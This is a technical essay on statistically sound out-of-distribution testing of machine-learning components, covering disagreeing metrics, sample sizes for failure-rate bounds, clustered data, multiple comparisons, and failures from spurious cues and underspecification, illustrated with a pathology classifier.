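Suppose the second hospital's pathologists have labelled 400 slides and the team has run its classifier on them. The error count alone isn't enough to decide whether to promote the classifier. Components can rank differently on different measures, and a sample of 400 slides is large enough to support only some claims about how often a component fails.

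### Measures that can disagree

Raw OOD accuracy is the share of correct answers on the probe. The drop is ID accuracy minus raw OOD accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is accuracy on the subgroup of cases the component handles worst, such as slides with a heavy stain. Consistency is the share of matched sets, such as scans of one slide from two machines, in which the component gives every item the same answer. Calibration is the agreement between a component's confidence and its accuracy. If a component is well calibrated, about 90% of the diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Average confidence minus accuracy is only a rough check of calibration, because overconfidence on some cases can cancel underconfidence on others.

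The table compares two classifiers, with made-up figures.

| Measure | Component A | Component B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the original hospital | 97% | 92% | A |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 88% | 86% | A |
| Drop | 9 points | 6 points | B |
| Accuracy on heavily stained slides (worst group) | 70% | 81% | B |
| Same diagnosis from both scanners | 90% | 88% | A |
| Average confidence minus accuracy at the second hospital | 8 points | 3 points | B |

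The drop in accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between components, because a classifier that scores 60% at both hospitals has no drop. It is more useful for finding out whether the new slides cause errors. Effective robustness refines it by comparing OOD accuracy with the value predicted from ID accuracy. Here the choice depends mostly on the heavily stained slides. If the laboratory can send all of those to a pathologist, A is the better classifier. If it can't, B's 11-point lead on them probably outweighs its two-point deficit in overall accuracy.

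Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when the groups are small. If a classifier is truly 90% accurate in each of ten groups of 20 slides, there is a 36% chance that its measured accuracy will be 75% or lower in at least one group by luck. The team should decide which groups matter before testing and collect enough slides in each.

Consistency matters most when nobody checks each answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find easy, in families of four closely related versions. The five best language models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants. A drop about this large is to be expected, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be correct will all be correct only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). A team that measures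 consistency should calculate the score expected from independent errors before it calls a component erratic. It should also require the answers to be correct, as Kelly and colleagues did, and not just to match.

Some scores mix confidence with correctness, and these can favour the less accurate component. Perplexity, a common score for language models, is one of them. For a component that answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a and always has confidence c, the logarithm of its perplexity is

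−a · ln(c) − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

and lower is better. A component with 90% accuracy and 99% confidence scores 0.47. One with 85% accuracy and 85% confidence scores 0.42, so it wins despite making half as many errors again.

Distribution shift makes such reversals more likely. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to classify whether a string of up to 16 bits has an odd number of ones, and saved a version every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, perplexity fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning that more accurate versions tended to have worse perplexity, and the most accurate version had one of the worst. It's safer to report accuracy and calibration separately.

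Confidence also matters because many systems discard answers below a confidence cut-off, and a cut-off that works in one setting can fail in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this on a car detector that uses LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distance. They chose a cut-off at which about 9% of accepted detections were wrong in clear weather. At the same cut-off in rain, 17% were wrong. AUROC, a standard measure of how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), did not reveal this increase. It was slightly better in rain, at 0.856 against 0.844. The rain data came from only 24 recorded scenes, which also differed from the clear-weather scenes in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause.

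When Patel and Jung set a stricter limit of 1% wrong detections, the thresholds that still met it after conditions changed kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A component can meet almost any error limit by leaving cases unanswered, so its error rate needs to be reported with the share of cases it answered.

### How many cases a pass requires

If a component's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

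p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because ln(0.05) is about −3. To claim a failure rate below 1%, a team needs 299 clean cases, and to claim one below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. With 400 clean slides, the team could claim a failure rate below about 0.75%.

Smaller tests often miss rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a language model. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of giving none on a test of that size. A clean result is still evidence against common failures, since a model that fails on 1% of prompts would pass only 0.5% of the time.

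If one case fails, showing a failure rate below 1% takes 473 cases instead of 299. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns policies trained by trial and error, gives the numbers for a looser claim, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Supporting that claim takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

Many components fail too often for these formulas to matter. If the classifier gets 352 of 400 slides right, its accuracy is 88%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 91%. This interval excludes the 97% on the record card but is too wide to separate components A and B in the table.

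All these bounds apply only to the distribution that the probe samples. Kaur points out that if every failure lies in a region of inputs that the test almost never reaches but real users reach nearly all the time, a test of any size can find no failures while the component fails constantly in use. If the classifier had no failures on 3,000 slides from the second hospital, that would support a strong claim about that hospital but no numerical claim about a third hospital.

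### Related cases and repeated runs

The rule of three also assumes independent cases, but test cases often aren't independent. Ten slides from one patient share the same tumour, and consecutive video frames show the same street.

Patel and Jung measured how much it matters whether LiDAR frames are treated as independent. They ran 240 tests of whether a cut-off chosen under one condition still met its limit under another. Of these, 168 were conclusive when each frame counted as an independent case, but only five were when each recorded sequence counted as one case. At a limit of 1%, they needed at least 299 independent units to choose a cut-off and another 368 to test it, because they allowed a smaller error probability for the test. The validation set of one of their two datasets had thousands of frames but only 150 sequences.

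When cases come in clusters, a common approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Kaur points out that many prompts in safety benchmarks are paraphrases built on the same templates. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274. The approximation is good enough for planning a test. For the final bound, Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering.

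A language model that samples its answers can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so a single run per prompt is a noisy measure. But five runs on each of 300 prompts are not 1,500 independent cases. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts instead of responses. The 95% interval for the share of bad prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. A user receives only one response, however, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published numbers. Reporting both counts would have solved this. For most probes, adding new prompts is more useful than running the old ones more times, unless the concern is variation between runs.

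### Many probes and the component already in use

Suppose a team runs 20 independent probes and treats any statistically significant drop as an alarm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each. A component with no real problem then has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error probability by the number of probes. With 20 probes and a 5% limit, each probe is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the suite just under 5%, but makes real drops harder to detect. Holm's method misses fewer of them. It uses each probe's p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real drop. The tester orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

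Teams can divide the error probability in the same way when they want several upper bounds to hold at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets a separate limit for each critical kind of mistake, such as a wrong amount or currency, and fixes the division in advance. With 20 bounds, each clean probe needs 597 cases instead of 299 to support "below 1%".

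A team doesn't need this correction to guard against promoting a bad component if the component must show a failure rate below the limit on every probe. A component that exceeds the limit on heavy stains still has to pass the heavy-stain probe, and has at most a 5% chance of doing so. But requiring a pass on every probe makes the team more likely to reject a good component. One with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 independent probes has only a 36% chance of passing them all. Larger probes reduce that risk, and so does combining probes that test nearly the same thing.

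It is often better to compare a new component with the one now in use than with a fixed limit, because the decision is whether to replace the current one. Comparing failure rates on separate samples takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that each model needs about 3,679 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Running both components on the same cases usually takes less data, because cases that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise.

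Suppose the old classifier gets 352 of the 400 slides right and the new one gets 364. Treated as separate samples, these results don't differ significantly (p is about 0.17). The team then compares the results slide by slide and finds that only the new classifier is right on 18 slides and only the old one on six. If the two were equally good, each of those 24 slides would be equally likely to favour either, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So the new classifier is probably better at this hospital.

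The six slides that only the new classifier gets wrong are worth reviewing whatever the p-value, because doctors may have learned to trust the old one on such cases. A team can also set a limit on these regressions. *RubricWorld* (2026) does so for changes to the rubrics that language models use for grading, and marks a claim as "unsupported" if even a perfect result on the available cases couldn't establish it. With a 5% error probability divided equally among four claims, showing that the regression rate is below 8% requires at least 53 cases, with no regressions among them.

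### Fixing the threshold in advance

The contract for restained slides (the same diagnosis on at least 95 of 100) is a weaker test than it looks. A classifier that truly changes its diagnosis on 8% of slides has an 18% chance of passing, while one that changes it on only 4% has a 21% chance of failing. With 100 slides, no threshold makes both errors rare, so the team has to decide which error it would rather risk, based on the consequences of each.

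Patel and Jung deal with this by allowing three outcomes. The component meets the target if the whole confidence interval for its error rate lies below the limit, and misses it if the whole interval lies above. Otherwise the result is "not determined". Suppose the team's limit is a 10% error rate and the classifier makes 36 errors on the 400 slides. The observed rate is 9%, but the interval runs from about 7% to 12%, so the team needs more slides. At a stage gate, "not determined" should count as not passing, because otherwise a team could pass any probe by making it small enough.

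The contract should fix the measure, groups and sample size as well as the threshold. A team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one on which its component does well, as the table of two classifiers shows. Before computing any outcomes, Patel and Jung stored a dated record in version control of their limits, error probability, conditions and predictions, and of what would count as a failed prediction. They say that they added the analysis by recorded sequence later, so readers can see which part of the plan changed. The plan should also state when to stop adding slides, because the ordinary 95% bound no longer holds if a team keeps adding them until the result looks good.

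### Lohn's experiment and calculation

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), an early argument for OOD testing, discusses where the limits should lie. Lohn objected to calling neural networks "brittle". A brittle component works well within certain bounds and breaks outside them, but Lohn argued that image classifiers weren't reliable enough within their bounds to fit that description and got worse only gradually outside them.

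Lohn illustrated the gradual decline by altering 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, each at ten strengths. The alterations were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large blocked patch, and many small blocked patches with about the same total area. Five standard networks then classified the altered photographs without retraining.

Accuracy mostly declined smoothly, but the curves had different shapes. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, then levelled off well above chance. All five networks were less accurate with many small patches than with one large patch. The two VGG networks were comparatively stable when brightness changed, while Inception and Xception were comparatively stable under noise, so the ranking on one alteration poorly predicted the ranking on another.

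The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than "AI is not so brittle", which is one of the paper's headings. The steepness of each curve depends on the strengths Lohn chose, which were less severe for two kinds of noise because those affected the networks more than people. An average over 1,000 images can also fall smoothly while the answer for each image flips suddenly. Lohn also did not test people on the same images. The results do show that a single pass or fail at one strength leaves out most of what a tester could learn, so the whole curve is worth plotting.

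The calculation about reliability is more persuasive. Safety standards set target failure rates by how much harm a failure could do. In aviation, these targets range from one failure per thousand hours for low-risk functions to one per billion hours for the most critical. A classifier that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, it can make at most one error in 36 million images, an accuracy of about 99.999997%. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time had accuracies in the high 80s per cent, or the high 90s if the right label only had to be among their top five guesses.

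By the rule of three, demonstrating that accuracy would take about 108 million independent images with no errors. The calculation counts every misclassified image as a system failure, which is too strict for most products. A car that misreads one frame can correct itself a tenth of a second later, and Lohn notes that redundant parts can make a system more reliable than any of its components. But errors on consecutive frames tend to occur together, so a designer can't find the chance of a longer failure by multiplying single-frame error rates.

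Even with these allowances, sampling alone can't support the strictest targets. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs. It proposes proving most of a program correct by symbolic reasoning and sampling only the rest. If the unproved part covers one input in 1,000, its failure rate only has to be below one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs to show. This method is hard to apply to image classifiers, because most existing proofs about them cover only small changes to a given image.

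### A failure rate for each degree of shift

Lohn proposed adding a new kind of safety level for OOD performance. Certifiers would define degrees of shift, perhaps with verbal labels ranging from "in-distribution" and "near-distribution" to "very far OOD". For each degree, they would estimate how often the component will encounter it and set an acceptable failure rate. The tester would then measure performance at every degree on real cases, possibly supplemented by artificial ones.

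Suppose 90% of slides are ordinary, with a limit of 1% errors, 8% are mildly shifted, with a limit of 5%, and 2% are strongly shifted, with a limit of 20%. A classifier exactly at its limits has an overall error rate of

0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.7%

The team can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of slides changes, as with the groups in a stratified test. With 10% strongly shifted slides and 82% ordinary ones, it becomes 3.2%. Looser limits also need fewer cases. Showing that an error rate is below 20% takes 14 slides without an error, while showing that it is below 1% takes 299. But an error's rarity is a weak reason for a loose limit if that error is also the most harmful one.

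The proposal leaves certifiers to decide what counts as "far", and a scale based on human difficulty, like that of Xu and colleagues, is only a partial answer. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) avoid a single scale by dividing the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night with a strong wind. They estimate a failure rate for each situation and weight it by how often that situation occurs. Each estimate has an uncertainty of W/(r + W), where r is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a choice between safe and unsafe. With W = 2, the uncertainty falls from 1 with no observations to 0.1 with 18. When they applied the method to a detector trained on street scenes, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

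### Whether an image test set can be large enough

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that image test sets usually can't support a safety claim, however many images they contain. A confidence interval depends on random sampling, and most image collections aren't random samples. Their makers choose some categories and fill them with whatever images are convenient, often from a search engine, which excludes any image that isn't online.

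Let N be the number of images the component could meet, n the number in the test set, and ρ the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the component's getting it right. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then

E[ρ²] · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ²

where σ² is the variance of correctness across all N images, at most ¼. Goldman and Tsotsos take a test set containing half of all possible images and a correlation of 0.1. The result is no more precise than a random sample of 100, with a typical error of up to five percentage points. Nobody can estimate ρ from the test set alone, and without it the only guaranteed bound on the error does not shrink as n grows.

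This shows that size can't make up for biased selection, but not that measured accuracies are usually far off. The guaranteed bound has to allow for the extreme case of a test set made up entirely of images the component gets right. The example of half the population is also unlike any real test set. The paper's limit on ρ means that a million images out of 10²⁰ could have a correlation of at most one in ten million. A correlation that small can still produce a large error in such a sample, but the actual correlation has to be measured. The paper's better evidence is the finding that classifiers did much worse on new test sets that researchers had collected by the same process as the originals.

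Goldman and Tsotsos accept that random samples are sometimes possible. Their example is every X-ray taken at one hospital in a year, if X-rays there change little from year to year. A random draw from the second hospital's slide archive would also qualify. Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses where someone has to show that a failure rate is below a specific threshold. Their argument therefore counts heavily against using web photographs to certify a car, but much less against probing a classifier at a named hospital before using it there.

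*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a method that may work for larger domains. The tester builds a probability model of the conditions a component will meet, calculates how many test cases are necessary, and draws them at random from the model. Because labelling that many real cases takes a long time, the paper recommends combining the method with simulation. The method restores random sampling, but from the model instead of the world, so the resulting bound is only as accurate as the model's list of conditions and their frequencies.

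Goldman and Tsotsos also ask how many shifts, and which ones, a component must handle before it can be trusted, and whether the test for each shift needs its own random sample. It does if the team wants to state a failure rate for that shift. A few shifted images chosen for convenience can still reveal a fault, because one clear failure shows that the fault exists.

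## Failures that probes bring to light

A failure on a probe doesn't show what caused the fault. The training data may have favoured a cue that doesn't hold in the new setting, or it may have allowed several solutions and training happened to produce a bad one. Retraining on the same data will reproduce the first kind of fault but may remove the second, so the team needs to know the cause before it plans a repair.

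### Cues that work only in the training data

D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink in the photographs, where doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The correlation is spurious because the ink predicts the diagnosis in the training data but will be absent from photographs taken before a doctor has examined the patient. The doctors may also have known things that a photograph doesn't show. If so, a network that uses the ink scores higher on the ID benchmark than one that ignores it, and developers who select for that score also select for reliance on the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Every well-trained network will have roughly the same defect, because ignoring the ink would lower its accuracy.

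Networks rely on spurious cues even when they don't need them. Suppose most cows in the training photographs stand on grass and most camels on sand. Even if shape alone always identifies the animal, classifiers still rely on the background. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, trace this to two imbalances in the data, which they call statistical and geometric skew.

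Statistical skew affects a classifier during training. Suppose y is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and each photograph is reduced to two numbers, shape and background. Shape always equals y, while background equals 2y in 90% of photographs and −2y in the rest. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and answers "cow" if the sum is positive. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes each one in proportion to the average of y times its number. That gives shape a weight of 1 and background a weight of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. A cow on sand has a shape of 1 and a background of −2, so it scores 1 × 1 + 1.6 × (−2) = −2.2 and the classifier calls it a camel. Further training reduces the background's influence, but slowly, because the steps get smaller as the errors shrink.

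Geometric skew affects even a fully trained classifier. Training tends to favour solutions with small weights, and separating many varied photographs by shape requires larger weights than separating a few. A classifier can therefore keep its weights small by using the background for the many typical photographs and shape mainly for the exceptions.

Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated the problem using two classes of handwritten digits with an artificial background. As they raised the correlation between background and class in the training data from none to perfect, accuracy on digits with the opposite background fell steadily. A team can count how often a suspected cue agrees with the label in its own training data. If they agree often, the team has good reason to build a probe in which they disagree.

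In language models the cue can be sentence structure. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo-2, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller dataset. It contained facts from several subject areas, and each area had its own grammatical pattern. When they put facts from one area into another area's pattern, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the smallest model, from 92% to 51% for the middle one and from 94% to 40% for the largest. When they kept the usual pattern but used antonyms that spoiled the meaning of the prompt, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the models still gave the expected answer at least 90% of the time.

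The similar drops suggest that the data caused the defect, since a thirteenfold increase in model size didn't remove it. But Shaib and colleagues had built the correlation into the dataset, so the experiment shows that models can learn such a cue, but not how often they do. Their results on existing data were mixed. In judging the sentiment of messages, OLMo-2-7B fell from 85% to 48% when synonyms replaced words in the prompt and the pattern came from another area. Llama-4-Maverick scored only 33% with either pattern.

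### Several solutions that fit equally well

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example of underspecification is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.4 with D = 5 and β = 0.25 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. Both pairs fit the early data, but the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak with D = 5, and about 48% with D = 20. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting values.

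Large neural networks can have the same problem, because they often have more adjustable weights than the data can determine. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and found that two versions with different random weights had the same in-distribution error. They could construct a small shift that roughly tripled one version's error and left the other's almost unchanged. One model passing a probe is therefore weak evidence that another model trained in the same way would pass.

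Real genetic data gave a similar result. Many gene variants are so closely correlated that a model can use one in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from different sets of variants, using data from mostly British volunteers. The models did about equally well on other British volunteers but varied widely on non-British ones. The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.135.

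To tell the two causes apart, a team can train the same component several times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. If the data caused the failure, every run should fail the probe to about the same extent. If the data didn't determine which solution the component learned, runs with nearly equal ID scores will differ on the probe. Both causes can be present at once. When a spurious cue doesn't raise the ID score, some runs may use it heavily and others hardly at all.

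### Fifty networks and an unseen camera

D'Amour and colleagues ran this test on several kinds of component, using the stratified, shifted and contrastive tests described earlier. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy on each test, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets, in percentage points. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at its highest strength. ObjectNet contains photographs of ordinary objects in unusual positions and settings.

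| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightened | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs scored almost the same on ImageNet, but the spread of their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. If those scores are normally distributed, about 95% of runs would score between 15% and 24% on pixelated images. A run's ImageNet score didn't help predict its scores on the corrupted images, since every correlation was statistically compatible with zero. Scores on different corruptions also correlated only weakly, so a run that did well on pixelated images did not reliably do well on blurred ones.

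Underspecification doesn't explain most of the damage, though. The average network lost 56 points on pixelated images, and even an unusually good run would have lost about 50. A team might gain a few points by trying more seeds, but it would need different data or a different method to recover the rest. More training data and a larger network reduced the weakness shared across runs in BiT, which lost only 31 points, but its results still varied from run to run.

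Average accuracy also hides differences in how models classify particular images. Two ResNet-50 runs with nearly equal overall scores classified 51% of ObjectNet images differently, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Routine retraining can therefore cause new errors on individual cases even if the overall score stays the same.

The medical results are closer to the case of the second hospital. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera, and the probe images came from a fifth. Performance varied more across the ten models on the new camera (287 images) than on the standard test set (3,712 images), and the difference in sample size doesn't easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the models had almost the same calibration on the four familiar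 cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic that had set a confidence cut-off for one of them would have had no good reason to use it for the other.

The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again tested ten models, this time comparing accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale. The models varied more than chance would easily explain for type IV (798 images, p = 0.03), but not for type II (437 images, p = 0.29), type III or type V. They call these results exploratory, and the type IV result would not meet the threshold of 0.0125 set by a Bonferroni correction for four tests.

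For language, they trained Google's BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, which gave 100 models for each task. On one task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but some models relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the random seed made about as much difference as changing the design. On a second task, judging how similar two sentences are, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

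Another task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, pairs that share many words usually do follow, so a model can score well by counting shared words. A probe called HANS includes pairs that share many words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first, such as "The judge was seen by the lawyer" and "The judge saw the lawyer". Accuracy on the ordinary test stayed within about one point across all 100 models, but results on HANS and most of the other stress tests varied much more, and the ordinary score usually predicted them poorly.

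The last example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions, with five seeds for each of three network designs. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, because the timing and choice of tests partly reflect hospital routine. Performance fell and became more variable. Two versions that differed only in their seed changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on ordinary data. A team could therefore remove this cue without losing ID accuracy, which it could not do with the ink marks.

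These experiments probably understate the problem, because in most of them D'Amour and colleagues varied only the seed, while developers also make arbitrary choices about learning rates, stopping times and data formats. Averaging the outputs of several runs doesn't reliably solve the problem, since some of those runs may generalise badly.

### Testing the model that will be used

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, and that comparing architectures or training methods requires models trained from several seeds. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction in *The MultiBERTs* and released 25 retrained copies of BERT so that researchers could test conclusions about the training procedure. At a stage gate, the team therefore has to probe the exact model it will promote, and repeat the probes after any retraining, even with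 the same code and data.

Retraining can also show whether the training procedure is at fault. If one run in five produces a bad model, five retrainings have a 33% chance of producing none, and it takes 14 to bring that chance below 5%. A handful of runs will therefore reveal severe instability but can't rule out occasional bad runs. Repeated runs also show which differences are too small to interpret. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been comparing fine-tuning recipes from single runs. When the researchers reran one recipe with new seeds, the variation from training was about twice the sampling variation that error bars usually show.

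Which stage of training a team repeats can matter a great deal. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) ran pretraining, the initial stage, 278 times with different seeds, teaching small networks distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate an angle from four cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities came either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the probe's examples combined cities from both regions.

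The 278 networks finished pretraining with errors within a 5% band. Their median accuracy on ordinary test questions was 89%, but on the mixed questions they scored from 7% to 50%. Low pretraining error was little help in choosing among them, since only two of the 27 networks with the lowest error were among the 15 best on the probe. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds usually changed the results much less than repeating the pretraining. A team that buys a pretrained model and repeats only the fine-tuning could therefore get similar results each time and overlook most of the uncertainty. In D'Amour and colleagues' language experiments, by contrast, both stages affected the results.

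Yang and Park also found that when the pretraining data contained no statement linking the Americas to the rest of the world, none of 30 fine-tuning runs got above about 20% on the mixed questions. Missing data had the same effect as a spurious correlation. In another experiment, they trained a poor network to imitate a good one's outputs on ordinary text. Its predictions moved closer to the good network's, but it did no better on the probe. Compressed or copied components therefore still need to be probed, even if they agree with the original on familiar inputs.

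The networks were tiny and their world was artificial, so the size of the spread may not carry over to commercial models. Yang and Park did find differences between versions of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, each of which has ten public pretrained versions. After fine-tuning, the Pythia-160M versions scored 21–32% on questions that required combining two separately learned facts, and the Pythia-410M versions scored 30–54%.

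Results for small groups need particular caution. Ganesh (2023), in *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trained 65 classifiers of perceived gender from photographs of faces, varying the seed, the network design and the training settings. Overall accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 93.17%, but accuracy for older Asian people ranged from 88.46% to 98.08%. These last two figures match 46 and 51 correct answers out of 52 exactly, so the ten-point range may reflect only five faces. The results on FairFace, a separate collection of faces, are firmer, and accuracy there varied about three times as much as ordinary accuracy. When Ganesh chose models by several of these extra measures together, the chosen models still differed on problems that the measures hadn't covered.

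### Inconsistent answers from current models

Customers can't retrain a leading commercial model, but they can ask it the same thing repeatedly, as Humanity's First Exam, the consistency test described earlier, does systematically. The five best models, which Kelly and colleagues found averaged 86%, scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest.

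The tasks look trivial. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. All five models produced at least one correct answer in every family of prompts, so they typically failed at something they could sometimes do. Across the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

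These percentages don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected the prompts for difficulty. They made variants only from seed prompts that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each seed prompt had 20 chances to produce an error, so one with a 1% chance of error per try would still pass this filter 18% of the time. They also required that a failure look absurd. The exam is better suited to comparing models and finding the kinds of task they fail.

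An exam like the one by Kelly and colleagues can serve at a stage gate as a consistency check inside the operating domain, but it isn't an OOD test. Although they wrote new prompts, a new picture of coffee mugs may closely resemble thousands in the training data, and the variants stay close to the seed prompt. A model can also be erratic on familiar inputs and consistently wrong on unfamiliar ones, so its consistency doesn't show whether an input is OOD.

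*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that a range of language models made remarkably similar mistakes on everyday reasoning problems, even on individual items. Similar training data could explain this, and if so, changing suppliers wouldn't help. But when every model fails the same item, the item itself is also worth checking for flaws.

### What a failed probe establishes

If the labels are right, a failed probe shows that this version of the component gives wrong answers on these inputs and that its in-distribution score did not rule them out. If the inputs are a random sample from the new setting, the team can also estimate a failure rate. The cause may be a spurious cue, an unlucky training run, missing training data or a software fault that alters the inputs. Retraining helps to distinguish these causes, and contrastive tests can isolate one difference at a time, but only if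 someone has thought to test the right one.

Probes can reveal failures that a check of recorded attributes, such as age and sex, would miss. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) trained classifiers on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on three other collections. They measured how much fine and coarse detail each image contained and used those measurements to sort the images into clusters. For fluid around the lungs in one American collection, AUROC (how well the classifier separates X-rays with the condition from those without) was between 0.82 and 0.87 for every group defined by age, sex or direction of view. In the worst cluster, it was 0.645.

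The cluster is still only a clue to what causes the errors. Halimi and colleagues formed it by merging every cluster with fewer than ten images, so its members may have little in common except being unusual. In the Spanish collection, performance on the equivalent group was better than average for two of the three conditions. Unusual detail in an image may cause the errors, or it may accompany another difference that does, such as the scanner. The American collection also has a reputation for label noise, so some of the apparent errors may not be errors.

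Probes can be mislabelled even when experts write them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. It later dropped 11 more questions, some of which were inconsistent or too vague to have a single answer. A model that reasons correctly can fail such questions.

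The way people build hard tests makes this worse. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rejected any question that a leading model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). If 3% of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model gets 80% of the sound questions right, this filter leaves 194 sound questions and about 30 faulty ones, because the model will almost never match a wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 3% to 13%. Humanity's First Exam and OODBench select cases in a similar way, although a wrong reference answer is much easier to spot in a count of coffee mugs than in graduate physics.

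A probe can also be unfair even when every label is correct, for instance if a blur has hidden the cell nuclei. Asking people to attempt the task helps to catch this, but it takes several people. Asking one person twice adds little, because in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, participants who got a problem wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again.

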